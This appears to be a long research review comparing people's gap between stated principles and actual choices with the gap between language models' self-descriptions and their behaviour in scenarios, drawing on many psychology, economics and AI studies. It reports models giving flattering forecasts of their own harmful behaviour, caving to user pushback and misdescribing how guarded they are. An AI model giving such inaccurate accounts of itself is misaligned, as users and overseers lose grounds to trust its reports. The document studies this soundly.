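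With only 15 people in the near-real version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of £2 or £3. Still, most of the original gap disappeared even though nothing was at stake. The longer description alone made people keep more than the short one did, so the number of rounds is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers think that a sparse description makes people imagine the situation, and that a moral rule against hurting others then outweighs imaginary money. In a related brain-imaging study, *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), hypothetical choices were closely associated with activity in brain areas involved in imagination, while real ones produced activity in areas that process emotion.

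### Choosing whom to harm

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version with mice. Each student saw a cage of five mice and a cage of one, both connected to a shock machine. Students were told that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but not lethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards.

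Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% refused to press the button. Among 83 students who read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not press it. Unlike in the cases above, neither choice is obviously the generous one. A student who says she would leave the single mouse alone and then presses the button has not failed to live up to an ideal in the way that someone who pockets £12 has. The size of the gap again depends on which choice is measured. People overstated their refusals by a factor of 2.1 but understated their willingness to press by only about a fifth.

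The researchers also tested whether people's answers to ten standard trolley-type dilemmas predicted what they did. The answers predicted choices in the imagined mouse dilemma but not in the real one. However, two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, found that the link was not significantly stronger for the imagined dilemma than for the real one. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the predictive value of hypothetical dilemmas than many people have taken it to be. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this, point out that their study was too small to test the difference, and call the study "far from conclusive".

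The students also did not fully believe in the shocks, and were on average 55% certain that none would be delivered. Excluding the 12 who were completely certain did not change the results, but most students in the "real" condition still thought their choice had a roughly even chance of having consequences.

In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues used people instead of mice. Participants decided whether to let two others receive painful shocks or to shock a third person instead. This time, according to Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, the answers participants had given to the hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier moderately predicted what they did. When they faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the harm more evenly. This limits how well any stated preference could predict conduct, since even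 a survey that matched the first choices perfectly would miss about a third of the second ones.

### Splitting money with a stranger

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. It is probably the simplest test of generosity, and researchers can switch between real and imaginary money while keeping everything else the same. The results are mixed and much less dramatic than those of the shock experiment. According to *Imagine being a nice guy*, Sefton found more selfish offers with a small real payment than an earlier experiment had with imaginary money, and Amir and colleagues found that people gave less when $1 was at stake online than when nothing was. Ben-Ner and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were slightly more generous with real money.

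The standard synthesis is a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel that covers 131 papers. Engel left the size of the stakes out of his main regression because including it would have lost too many observations. He did include whether the game was paid, and found no significant effect. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages in his data and recorded whether each participant only gave money or was both a giver and a receiver. With this added, payment had a statistically significant effect on giving. The effect was only about 3.4 percentage points of the sum to be divided, and it appears only after controlling for the rules of the game, which is a reason for caution.

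Experiments may find a small hypothetical bias partly because some participants don't realise that the money is imaginary. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat had 1,195 people split £1 online. Some were paid, some had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, and some were told that the money was hypothetical. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* describes a separate study of 299 people, in which many who read standard hypothetical instructions still expected real money. The confusion eased only when the instructions said that "unfortunately, the money is not real". The researchers suggest that this could explain why imaginary and real payments often produce similar results. If so, the usual dictator game understates the gap between what people say they would give and what they actually give.

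### Why people fall short, and what could apply to a model

The studies above mix three causes. People may be wrong about themselves, want to look good, or sincerely intend to act and then fail to. These causes have different implications for models, so it helps to work out which ones are present in each experiment.

People's misjudgement of themselves probably explains much of the gap in the shock experiment. In the near-real version, participants could still look generous without losing real money, and they had just met the person they would be shocking. If people had mainly wanted to seem kind, they should have given up the imaginary £20 there as well. They kept most of it, which suggests that people reading the short description had failed to picture how they would behave. Epley and Dunning's results fit this explanation, because students predicted one another's behaviour quite accurately.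 They seem to have known how people behave but not applied that knowledge to themselves.

There is less evidence that people overstate their generosity to look good. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use hypothetical answers to signal virtue, but they did not test this. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt watched, and found no significant link with how much money they kept. This doesn't settle the matter, because only 15 people answered, all in the real condition, and any inflation from concern for appearances should be in the imagined answers. People may also want to look good to themselves rather than to others, which a question about being watched would miss. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes experiments by Klein and Epley which suggest that people mostly think of themselves as less bad than others, not as better.

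People fail to act on a sincere intention only when time or difficulty comes between the statement and the act. Someone who means to vote can fall ill or find a long queue. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* found that attitudes are more weakly linked to behaviour when people see the behaviour as difficult, and Hagger's meta-analysis of health behaviours found that how well intentions predict an act depends partly on how much control people think they have over it. Habit also plays a part, because people do many everyday things without deciding to. None of this applies to the shock and mouse experiments, where people chose and acted in the same moment. All three causes could contribute to the gap in voting, but the numbers don't separate them.

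A model could well be wrong about itself. Its answer to a general question and its choice in a scenario come from different prompts and may not agree. The general answer may also resemble what people write about themselves, so if people overrate themselves, a model that learned from their writing could do the same. Researchers could test this more directly than they can with people by describing a scenario in full, asking the model to forecast its choice, and then presenting the same scenario in many fresh sessions.

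A model could also act as if it wanted to look good, even if it wants nothing. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that sound principled, training will make such answers more common, perhaps more so for general statements than for scenarios in which no option sounds clearly better. To distinguish this effect from the model simply being wrong about itself, a researcher would need to vary whether the prompt suggests that someone is judging the answer.

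In most of the model experiments, a model can't fail to carry out an intention. A model that picks an option in a described dilemma has finished as soon as it answers, so it can't forget, run out of time or find the task harder than it expected. Such failures could matter in designs like that of Wang and colleagues, where a model might choose to alphabetise 160 items and stop after 90. Sheeran's 0.53 and the gap of 29 percentage points in voting are poor yardsticks for scenario experiments, because both include people who meant what they said but were prevented from doing it. A model could therefore look more consistent than people just because nothing could prevent it from acting.

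## The case that models' gaps are of ordinary human size

People's principles often fail to predict their choices, so the same gap in a language model may not be unusual. Developers first train a model to predict human text, in which people state their principles and also describe or recommend what to do in particular situations. If the two don't match in people, a model that has learned both well should show a similar mismatch. On this view, a gap between a model's general statements and its choices needs no special explanation, such as a hidden goal, and only a gap larger than people's is alarming.

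If this argument is right, people and models will show similar gaps on the same test, which researchers can check. The argument also guards against a double standard, since few people would stop taking a friend's advice because her stated values don't perfectly predict it.

One weak point in this argument is that developers keep training models after the models have learned to predict text. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models that had only learned to predict text, and to versions of the same models further trained as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied about 40% less between runs. If this later training changes how models describe themselves more than it changes what they choose, their gap could be larger than the one in the text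 they learned from.

The argument's other weak point is that text mostly records what people say about their conduct. A model can learn that people praise honesty in general and recommend a white lie in a particular case. It has much less opportunity to learn how much more people pledge than they pay. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a human-sized gap between general answers and scenario choices, but little basis for predicting hypothetical bias.

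### The same questions for people and models

The best direct test is Huang and colleagues' *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026). They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. To measure stated values, they gave people and models a standard questionnaire of 40 short statements. Respondents rated how well each statement described them on a scale from 1 to 6.

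To measure choices, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from the discussion site Reddit. Language models wrote a short action for each value in each situation, without mentioning the action's benefits. Each question offered four of these actions. In one, a parent complains that the father of their three-year-old plans to take the boy to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The respondent can recommend insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting to revisit the agreement, concentrating on the boy's enjoyment, or reminding the father of the family's traditions. The last option clearly represents the value of tradition. A respondent's enacted values are those whose actions the respondent tends to pick.

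Huang and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, five American and five Chinese, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2. They also recruited 55 people in the United States and kept the answers of 47, who each faced 107 scenarios. Questionnaire scores correlated with scenario choices at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Both correlations are weak, and with so few respondents the difference between them may be due to chance. This result appears to fit the argument from human inconsistency.

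The two groups had similar averages, but the models' choices were nearly identical to one another. Correlations between models were about 1.0, while those between people ranged from -0.79 to 0.98, so some pairs of people had almost opposite priorities. Testing the ten models was therefore close to testing one respondent ten times, which makes the 0.32 much weaker evidence about models in general than it looks. Because the models' choices hardly differ, the test also can't show whether a model that professes a value more strongly than other models chooses it more often.

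Some of this agreement may come from how the researchers built the questions. The prompts asked models for the "most appropriate" or best action, and language models had written the options. In the bouncy castle example, proposing a meeting is the diplomatic answer, and a model could pick it without giving any weight to the value behind it. If the human participants saw similar wording, it matters for their answers too. Someone may prize achievement in her own life and still not recommend it to a stranger with a toddler, and here that would look like inconsistency.

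People's answers were also noisy. When the researchers repeated some scenarios, participants gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Random guessing among four options would match 25% of the time, so that rate is what we would expect if people had a settled answer to about 59% of the scenarios and guessed on the rest. Bostyn and colleagues' participants were also inconsistent when they faced the same real shocks twice.

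Noise like this lowers a correlation even when people's values do guide their choices. Each value was available in only about 43 of the 107 scenarios. A participant who guessed throughout would pick each value about 25% of the time it was available, but chance could easily move that figure by 13 percentage points in either direction. The participant would then seem to have priorities that no questionnaire could predict. The true correlation between people's values and their choices is therefore probably higher than 0.41. The models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so this noise explains less of their shortfall. People may therefore be more consistent than models by a wider margin than the correlations of 0.41 and 0.32 suggest.

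Huang and colleagues also tested whether models behave differently when told to hold a value. They asked models either to pick the action that best reflected a value, such as security, or to answer as a person who lives by that value. Accuracy was up to 6.6% lower when models answered as the person. The researchers call this a role-play aversion, but without a human figure for comparison, it is unclear whether people asked to play a part would do better.

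### What the participants' choices leave out

By economists' definitions, the questionnaire and the scenarios both record stated preferences, for people as well as for models. Huang and colleagues describe the scenario choices as enacted values, but nobody in the study had to carry out a choice. A participant who recommended a meeting with the boy's father, for example, didn't have to arrange one.

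The comparison is fairer than most because neither group had anything at stake, so the difference between real and imagined stakes can't explain why the two correlations differ. But for the same reason, the study can't measure hypothetical bias. The 0.41 correlation measures how well people's answers to one kind of question predict their answers to another.

The human gap between principle and conduct could be much larger, as it was in FeldmanHall and colleagues' shock experiment. If Huang and colleagues had run only the written version of such an experiment, people's choices would have seemed to fit their generous principles quite well. A model that made the same choices would have matched only what people thought they would do. The opposite error is also possible, since Teper and colleagues found that people cheated less than they expected to.

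So the study supports only the claim that models in 2025 were about as consistent as people across two questionnaires, one general and one specific. This is narrower than the claim people sometimes draw from it, but still useful, because most experiments on models' gaps have this form. The models may also have read the Reddit posts and replies during training, so some of their choices could be recollections of other users' advice.

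### Traits that should predict behaviour

Han and colleagues' main experiment suggests that models' self-descriptions are less informative than people's. Many studies have linked people's personality traits to their behaviour, finding for example that extraverts tend to take more risks and conscientious people fewer. Han and colleagues tested whether a model's self-reported traits predict its behaviour in the same direction as people's do.

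They tested 12 models trained as assistants, from small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model rated itself on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on self-regulation. It then did five tasks:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would cost points and end the game.
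- In a test of social bias, it sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two groups, such as Black and White.
- It answered factual questions and rated its confidence, which the researchers compared with its accuracy.
- It then rated its confidence in the same answers again, which showed whether it was consistent.
- It gave a verdict on a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user taking the opposite side, to see whether it would give in.

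For each pair of trait and task, the researchers checked whether the link ran in the direction that human studies suggest. A model whose traits were unrelated to its behaviour would match about half the time by chance. Match rates ranged from 45% to 62% across traits and from 45% to 57% across tasks. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, more than chance should produce, but only 52% of those ran in the expected direction. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched 43% to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, but only Qwen3 235B's rate could be distinguished from chance.

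In a second experiment, Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as far more agreeable, but under most versions of the instruction they gave in to users about as often as before. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments with people, treatments that strengthened intentions changed behaviour a little over half as much as they changed intentions. The models' behaviour therefore usually followed their self-descriptions less closely than people's behaviour followed their intentions. The comparison is loose, because telling a model to play a character is different from persuading a person to change her plans.

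If people's traits predict their conduct in known directions and models' traits do so no better than chance, the gap is larger in models than in people. This is the strongest evidence from 2025 against the view that models' gaps are of ordinary human size, but it has two problems.

First, the human directions come from earlier literature, and no participants did the five tasks. People would not have scored 100% either. If a trait and a behaviour have a true correlation of 0.1, a study of 100 people will find the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The models' 50% or 60% should be compared with what people would score on these tasks, which is unknown.

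The second, more serious problem is that psychologists compare different people, whereas Han and colleagues fitted each model separately to get their match rates. They were comparing 27 runs of the same model under different system prompts, amounts of randomness and repetitions. This is closer to questioning one person 27 times and checking whether she takes more risks on days when she feels more extraverted. A model that always describes itself as agreeable and always gives in to users would be describing itself correctly, but because neither its self-description nor its behaviour would vary, the researchers would find no link between them. Training as an assistant makes this more likely because it makes self-descriptions more uniform. The results therefore show that small changes in a model's self-description don't track its behaviour in human ways, but they are much weaker evidence that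 the description itself is wrong.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison on models released in 2026. Several researchers have tested newer models without comparing them to people, and their results mostly look less favorable to the view that models' gaps are of ordinary human size.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) is the closest in subject. It also uses Schwartz's ten values and requests for advice, but lets models write their replies freely. A model first stated whether advice to that particular user should encourage each value, discourage it or leave it alone. Another model then judged which values the reply supported. On a score where 1 means the reply perfectly matched the stated values, Gemini 3 Flash got 0.48, or 0.50 when it reasoned first, and random labels got 0.31.

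This is a poor result, given that the stated values concerned the same situation as the replies, and Kraus found that people's attitudes predict behaviour better when the two are equally specific. But the scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. If a model endorses six values and mentions two of them in a short reply, the scoring counts it as neutral on the other four. A person writing a short reply would lose points in the same way.

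For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote a questionnaire about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave it to 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same habits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because correlations of at least 0.55 were possible despite it.

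The study used people only as raters, so it has no human gap to compare with the 0.09. But the pattern differs from what psychologists find in people, whose self-ratings agree best with other people's ratings of them when a trait is easy to observe. Models' self-ratings agreed best with the raters on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40, which fits the human pattern. But the raters agreed with one another most reliably about how guarded a model was, and the correlation for that trait was -0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Contreras also wrote both general statements and short scenarios about the same habits, much as Huang and colleagues did for values, and the two kinds of question ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders.

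In the most recent test, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given school subject if a user pushed back. Across situations, the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact questions raised this to 0.24. The largest models forecast their own behaviour no better than the small ones.

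The 0.04 partly reflects Llama 3.3 70B's forecast that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored any constant forecast as zero, so a person who insisted that she never gives in would also get zero.

A comparison by Blandfort and Pawar is the best evidence so far that models make the same kind of errors as people. When they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, the correlation was 0.28, at least as good as the 0.24 for self-forecasts. The self-forecasts were also more flattering, with rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower. Epley and Dunning's students made the same mistake about voting.

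The resemblance doesn't show that the gaps are of similar size. People who intend to act are much more likely to do so than people who don't, so people seem to know something about themselves that they couldn't learn from knowing people in general. Blandfort and Pawar looked for an equivalent in models and found almost none. Each model's forecasts matched other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own.

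### Whether a human-sized gap would be harmless

The argument from human inconsistency also assumes that a gap people would tolerate in one another is acceptable in a model. This would be doubtful even if the two gaps were the same size.

People's inconsistencies differ from person to person, so they partly cancel out across a population. Models' choices seem to be much more alike. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) put 2,262 everyday dilemmas to 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and had ten people choose an action in each. Where people were evenly divided, a typical model gave the same answer in more than 90% of repeated attempts. On average, at least 83% of ten models from different families chose the same action, whereas the more common side in ten coin tosses would average about 62%. The researchers told the models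 to commit to one action, which rules out hedging but doesn't explain why they chose the same one. So if a model's advice departs from its stated values, millions of users may get advice that departs in the same way, and switching to another company's chatbot may not help.

The other difficulty, as *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be self-consistent, points out, is that a gap between a model's self-description and its behaviour can lead users and developers to trust it when they shouldn't. This concern applies however large the gap is in people. Someone whose friend calls herself careful can check that against years of knowing her, but a new user of a chatbot may have little to go on besides its own account. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that such a user would do slightly better to ask how AI assistants in general behave.

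## The case that the gap comes from how the question is asked

Researchers can change the size of the gap they measure in the same model or person by altering the permitted answers, the wording or the scoring, though people on both sides of the argument about human inconsistency mostly take the measured gap as given. Those who think the gap comes from how the question is asked attribute much of it in models, and some of it in people, to these choices. On this view, comparing a model's figure with a human one makes little sense unless researchers used similar methods on both.

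### Forced answers and scoring

One of Gu and colleagues' question sets is about gender stereotypes. The general question asks whether language models should avoid them in occupational roles, yes or no. In the scenarios, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room, and the model must pick "she" or "he" to complete the next sentence. A model that always answers yes to the general question and picks pronouns by coin toss has no stereotype, but half its pronouns will match the stereotype by chance. If only the other half count as following the principle, its deviation is 0.5, which is higher than the average for either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

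Lydia Nottingham, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, calls herself an apologist for forced choices between two options. But in a blog post she objects to calling these pronoun choices gender bias, and to telling a model that it is an attractive man named Peter.

Whether other responses count as deviations depends on how literally one reads the principle. In the self-driving car scenarios, GPT-4.1 followed its general answer and swerved when that would kill one person. When swerving would kill two, it drove on, and Gu and colleagues counted this as a deviation. But accepting one death to prevent five doesn't commit someone to accepting two. The average deviation also depends heavily on which questions the researchers wrote, since GPT-4.1's was 0.06 on one set and 1.00 on another.

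The size of the gap also depends on how it is scored. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows fastest when a model often does something that its general answers implied was nearly impossible. If a model backs a principle 90% of the time in general and follows it 50% of the time in scenarios, the divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If the figures are 99% and 59%, it is 1.22, although the drop is 40 percentage points in both cases.

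GPT-4.1's average divergence was 0.70 and Gemini's was 0.42, even though their average deviations were almost the same. Gu and colleagues conclude that context has a much stronger influence on GPT's underlying principles. A simpler explanation is that GPT's general answers were more one-sided, so a shift of the same size raised its divergence more. The scores also have technical problems. On the set where GPT's deviation was 1.00, it went from always choosing a principle to never choosing it, or the reverse. The true divergence is then infinite, so the reported 2.5 must depend on whatever small number the researchers substituted for zero. For one question about risk, they report a deviation of 0.31 and a divergence of 0.000 for Gemini, which can't both come from the same answers.

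Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the three models. It took no side in about 84% of its answers to the general questions, so they left it out of the comparison and it has no measured gap. They suspect that its training taught it to avoid criticism. Neutrality may also be the correct answer to a question that leaves out the details.

### Letting models decline to choose

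*Mind the Gap* tests what happens when models may give neutral answers. To get a stated ranking of 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and protection, it asks 24 models which value in each pair should take priority, using five different wordings. To see what the models choose, it uses 3,000 dilemmas, some of which cast the model as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. When a model picks an action, the values behind it score a win and the values behind the other action score a loss. The paper then uses these results to rank the values by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players.

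They then compared the two rankings under three sets of rules. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between a model's consistency and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, for the 16 models that had a score.

| General question | Dilemma | Agreement between rankings | Link with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | -0.2 |
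| May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | Must choose | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | Near zero or negative for many models | -0.04 |

Two random orderings of 16 values often have a correlation of 0.2 by chance. At that correlation, a value's positions in the two lists typically differ by about six places, compared with three to four places at 0.7. Llama's stated and chosen priorities therefore look unrelated or fairly similar, depending on whether the researchers let it answer "it depends". The table's evidence on whether more capable models are more consistent is also mixed. Of the three figures, only the 0.58 is statistically significant.

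The improvement plausibly comes from removing arbitrary answers. A model with no settled priority between privacy and justice must still pick one under the forced format, and that arbitrary answer counts as much in the ranking as a firm one. The researchers set the models to give the same answer every time, but this only repeats the arbitrary choice. When models can decline to choose, those pairs drop out of the ranking.

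Dropping neutral answers has the opposite effect in the dilemmas. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, which left very few choices to build a ranking from. The researchers call the correlation an unreliable summary in such cases. A correlation near zero then means that they failed to measure the model's priorities, and it is not evidence that the model acts against those priorities.

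The researchers also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction and telling it always to choose the action that the higher-ranked value supported. A few small models became modestly more consistent, but many others became less consistent, including all the Claude models. The researchers report that Liu and colleagues, who tried something similar, improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

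If badly posed questions caused the whole gap, models that had a ranking and a rule for applying it should have done better than this. But a language model labeled each action with the values it represents, and people then checked the labels. A model that classifies reporting a colleague as justice, when the label is truthfulness, could follow its ranking exactly and still lose points.

### A rating and a bet

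Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, changed the format even more between testing what models say and testing what they choose. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm to do each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

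The researchers then picked six tasks and showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had to bet $100 on one of them. The algorithm was the better predictor in exactly half the trials, but the models bet on it about 70% of the time when the task was predicting students' performance. Even for heart disease, they bet on the algorithm 53% of the time and on the doctor 35%, and the remaining answers were neutral.

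Bo and colleagues expressed the gap as a ratio, dividing how often a model favoured the human in its ratings by how often it bet on the human. The median ratio was 2.62, with a range from 1.29 to 8.52. This ratio resembles a calibration factor but isn't comparable to one, because a model can have a ratio above 1 without making a mistake. For example, a model might rate human experts higher on every task and then always bet on the better record, favouring the human in 100% of its ratings and 50% of its bets. Its ratio would be 2 because it favoured experts when it had no information about their record and followed the record when it had one.

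So a ratio of 2.62 is much less striking than it seems, though the experiment did find a real bias. Most of the models were more likely to spot the better predictor when it was an algorithm than when it was a person. This bias appears in the bets alone, which all used the same format.

The researchers repeated the work in January 2026 with six newer models from the same three companies, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude 4.5. The average difference in the ratings was close to zero, the models bet more accurately, and the gap had slightly reversed. The instrument was the same, so the original gap must have depended on the model as well as the instrument. The researchers acknowledge that they followed two existing human experiments instead of designing prompts that could be compared directly.

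### Warnings and certainty questions for people

Economists have deliberately changed the size of the human gap for decades. The best-known method is cheap talk, a script that Cummings and Taylor introduced in 1999. Researchers use it to tell respondents that people in earlier surveys overstated what they would pay, and to ask them to answer as if they were spending their own money.

Another method is the certainty follow-up. After someone says yes to a price, researchers ask how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and count an unsure yes as a no. Loomis tallied the results of tests that compared each method with actual payments.

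| Method | Estimates | Bias eliminated | Bias reduced | No effect | Over-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty follow-up | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that the script lowers stated values by about 20%. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), a press release about their earlier meta-analysis, gives a reduction of 41%. The two numbers are compatible because the 20% is a share of the stated value and the 41% is a share of the gap. If people say they would pay $200 but actually pay $100, lowering the stated value by 20% brings it to $160 and removes 40% of the gap.

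The effect of the same 20% cut would depend on the size of the gap. If people say $135 and pay $100, the cut brings the stated amount down to $108 and removes about three quarters of the gap. If they say $110 and pay $100, it brings the stated amount down to $88, which is now an understatement. This is a simplification, since Penn and Hu found that cheap talk works better where the real bias is larger. They suggest that some researchers found no effect because there was little bias to remove. The script can also increase the bias, as in a study by Aadland and Caplan, where it raised stated values.

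Certainty follow-ups look much better, with a reduction of 99% according to Crane, but researchers have to choose how certain a "yes" must be to count. In the juicer example, 54 of 100 people said they would buy and 40 of another 100 bought. Suppose that 48 of the 54 rated their certainty at 5 or higher, 40 at 7 or higher and 30 at 9 or higher. The calibration factor is then 1.35 with no cutoff, 1.2 with a cutoff of 5, exactly 1 with a cutoff of 7 and 0.75 with a cutoff of 9. Depending on the cutoff, the same 54 answers can therefore show that people overstate, accurately report or understate what they would buy.

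Loomis reports that a cutoff of about 7 matches actual donations reasonably well, but that the right cutoff is hard to know without a group that really pays. If donations understate people's true values, a cutoff that matches them is too strict. Recoding can only turn a yes into a no, so when people's answers are already accurate, it can leave the estimate unchanged or make it too low.

Some economists ask respondents what other people would pay, and in two sets of laboratory experiments this eliminated hypothetical bias. Blandfort and Pawar similarly asked models about AI agents in general, which produced better forecasts than asking models about themselves.

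The closest parallel to the "Depends" option is a third answer that economists added to surveys that had offered only yes or no at a fixed price. In the yes-or-no version, someone who values wolves at $10 and faces a price of $50 may say yes because a no would suggest that she doesn't care about wolves at all. The third answer allowed people to support the programme but not at that price. Stated values fell, because the yes-or-no format had been producing answers that people didn't quite mean. In a later test with six payment options, stated values were slightly below real ones.

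### Which version to compare with people

In the standard payment experiment with people, only the payment differs between the groups, so the wording can't create the difference between them. A warning can shrink the bias by offsetting it, so this doesn't show that the wording caused it. In most of the model experiments, the two sides differ in format, such as a general question and a dilemma, or a rating and a bet. Format alone can therefore produce a gap in models, so the way the question is asked is a much more plausible explanation for their gap than for people's.

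Economists can also check whether a new format makes answers more accurate. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examined 56 articles on correcting the bias in choice experiments. They distinguish studies that compare the corrected answers with a realistic benchmark from those that only compare hypothetical surveys with and without the correction. Studies without a benchmark can show that a technique changes people's answers, but not that the new answers are more accurate. The format changes in *Mind the Gap* are tests of this weaker kind. Nobody knows Llama's true priorities, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 shows only that the two rankings agree more.

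Choosing the question format that gives the highest agreement would be circular, because it assumes that the model is consistent and then treats the match between its two rankings as evidence of consistency. An economist who picks a certainty cutoff because it matches real payments avoids this problem, since the payments are evidence from outside the survey.

The most defensible version is the middle row of the table, where models may decline the general question but not the dilemma. That would be true even if the correlation had been lower. A general question about privacy and justice leaves out the details that would settle it, so "it depends" is a sensible answer and forcing a choice adds noise. In a dilemma, those details are given and somebody has to act. An AI system monitoring a clinical trial, for example, either reports a problem or doesn't, and answering "it depends" amounts in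 practice to not reporting it.

A model's gap should be compared with a human gap measured under similar conditions. In Atozou and colleagues' data, people overstate much less when researchers apply a correction. Letting a model decline to answer, or warning it that models overstate their principles, is also a correction, so the model should then be compared with people who had one too. Comparing it with uncorrected people would make the model look better than it should. For rankings of values, the fair test would be to give people the same 16 values and the same dilemmas under each of the three sets of rules.

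Those who think the gap is real can fairly reply that if it persists in every reasonable format, the format can't be the cause. Some of the evidence meets this standard. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 choose a partner as Peter, it picked the better-looking candidate, but as Kate it picked the one with the higher income. The two scenarios have the same format and the same trade-off. When asked to explain its choices, the model talked about compatibility and never mentioned gender. These are single illustrative answers that would need repeating with other names, but a difference that held up would be hard to blame on how the question was asked. Even in the most favourable format, Llama's two rankings disagreed by several places per value.

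The reply is too strict if it means that only gaps that survive every format count. Typical hypothetical bias in people almost disappears with the right warning or cutoff, but economists still consider it real because many government and company surveys use neither. Similarly, users ask chatbots general questions in one conversation and ask for a decision in another, without giving the model an option to abstain. For these users, the gap in the forced format is the one that matters, even if a better questionnaire would remove it.

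Champ, Moore and Bishop advise economists who don't know which certainty cutoff is right to report estimates for several. Researchers testing a language model could likewise report the correlation under each format, along with the share of neutral answers. A range of 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama is less satisfying than a single number, but it would stop anyone from calling the model consistent or inconsistent by quoting only one end.

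## The case that the comparison fails because a model's costs are only stipulated

Better questions can make a model's answers agree more closely, but the model still has nothing to lose. Under a literal reading of the economists' definition of hypothetical bias, this rules out the comparison with people.

### Two groups that only imagine

In the payment experiments, the two groups differ only in whether their choices have real consequences, so the consequences must explain the difference in their answers. In most model experiments, neither what the model says nor what it chooses has real consequences, so the gap must come from something else, such as the wording, the amount of detail or the options. On this argument, a typical human overstatement of 40% to 60% can't show whether a model's gap is large or small, because it measures the effect of real consequences, which those model experiments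 never varied.

The juicer experiment would have the same problem if nobody paid. Suppose researchers asked one group whether people should spend money on kitchen appliances, and another whether they would buy this juicer for $10, with no sale in either case. The answers would probably differ, but economists would not call the difference hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues would have excluded the study, since they accepted only experiments with an actual value to divide the hypothetical value by.

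People give different answers to two versions of a hypothetical question, as FeldmanHall and colleagues found when they lengthened the written description of the shock experiment. The gap in most model experiments is much more like this difference than like the difference between imaginary and real shocks.

Wang and colleagues make this objection to Gu and colleagues, whose "revealed" preferences come from scenarios such as the self-driving car. Gu and colleagues' formal definitions support the objection. A stated preference is the principle that a model is most likely to follow without any context, and a revealed preference is the one it is most likely to follow in a given context. A deviation occurs when the two differ. Neither definition includes a payoff, so a model would get the same score whether or not a real car swerved. Gu and colleagues think the gap arises because a model infers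 a guiding principle from the details of a scenario, and small changes in the details can change the principle. This explanation is worth studying, but it is about context rather than the stakes involved in hypothetical bias.

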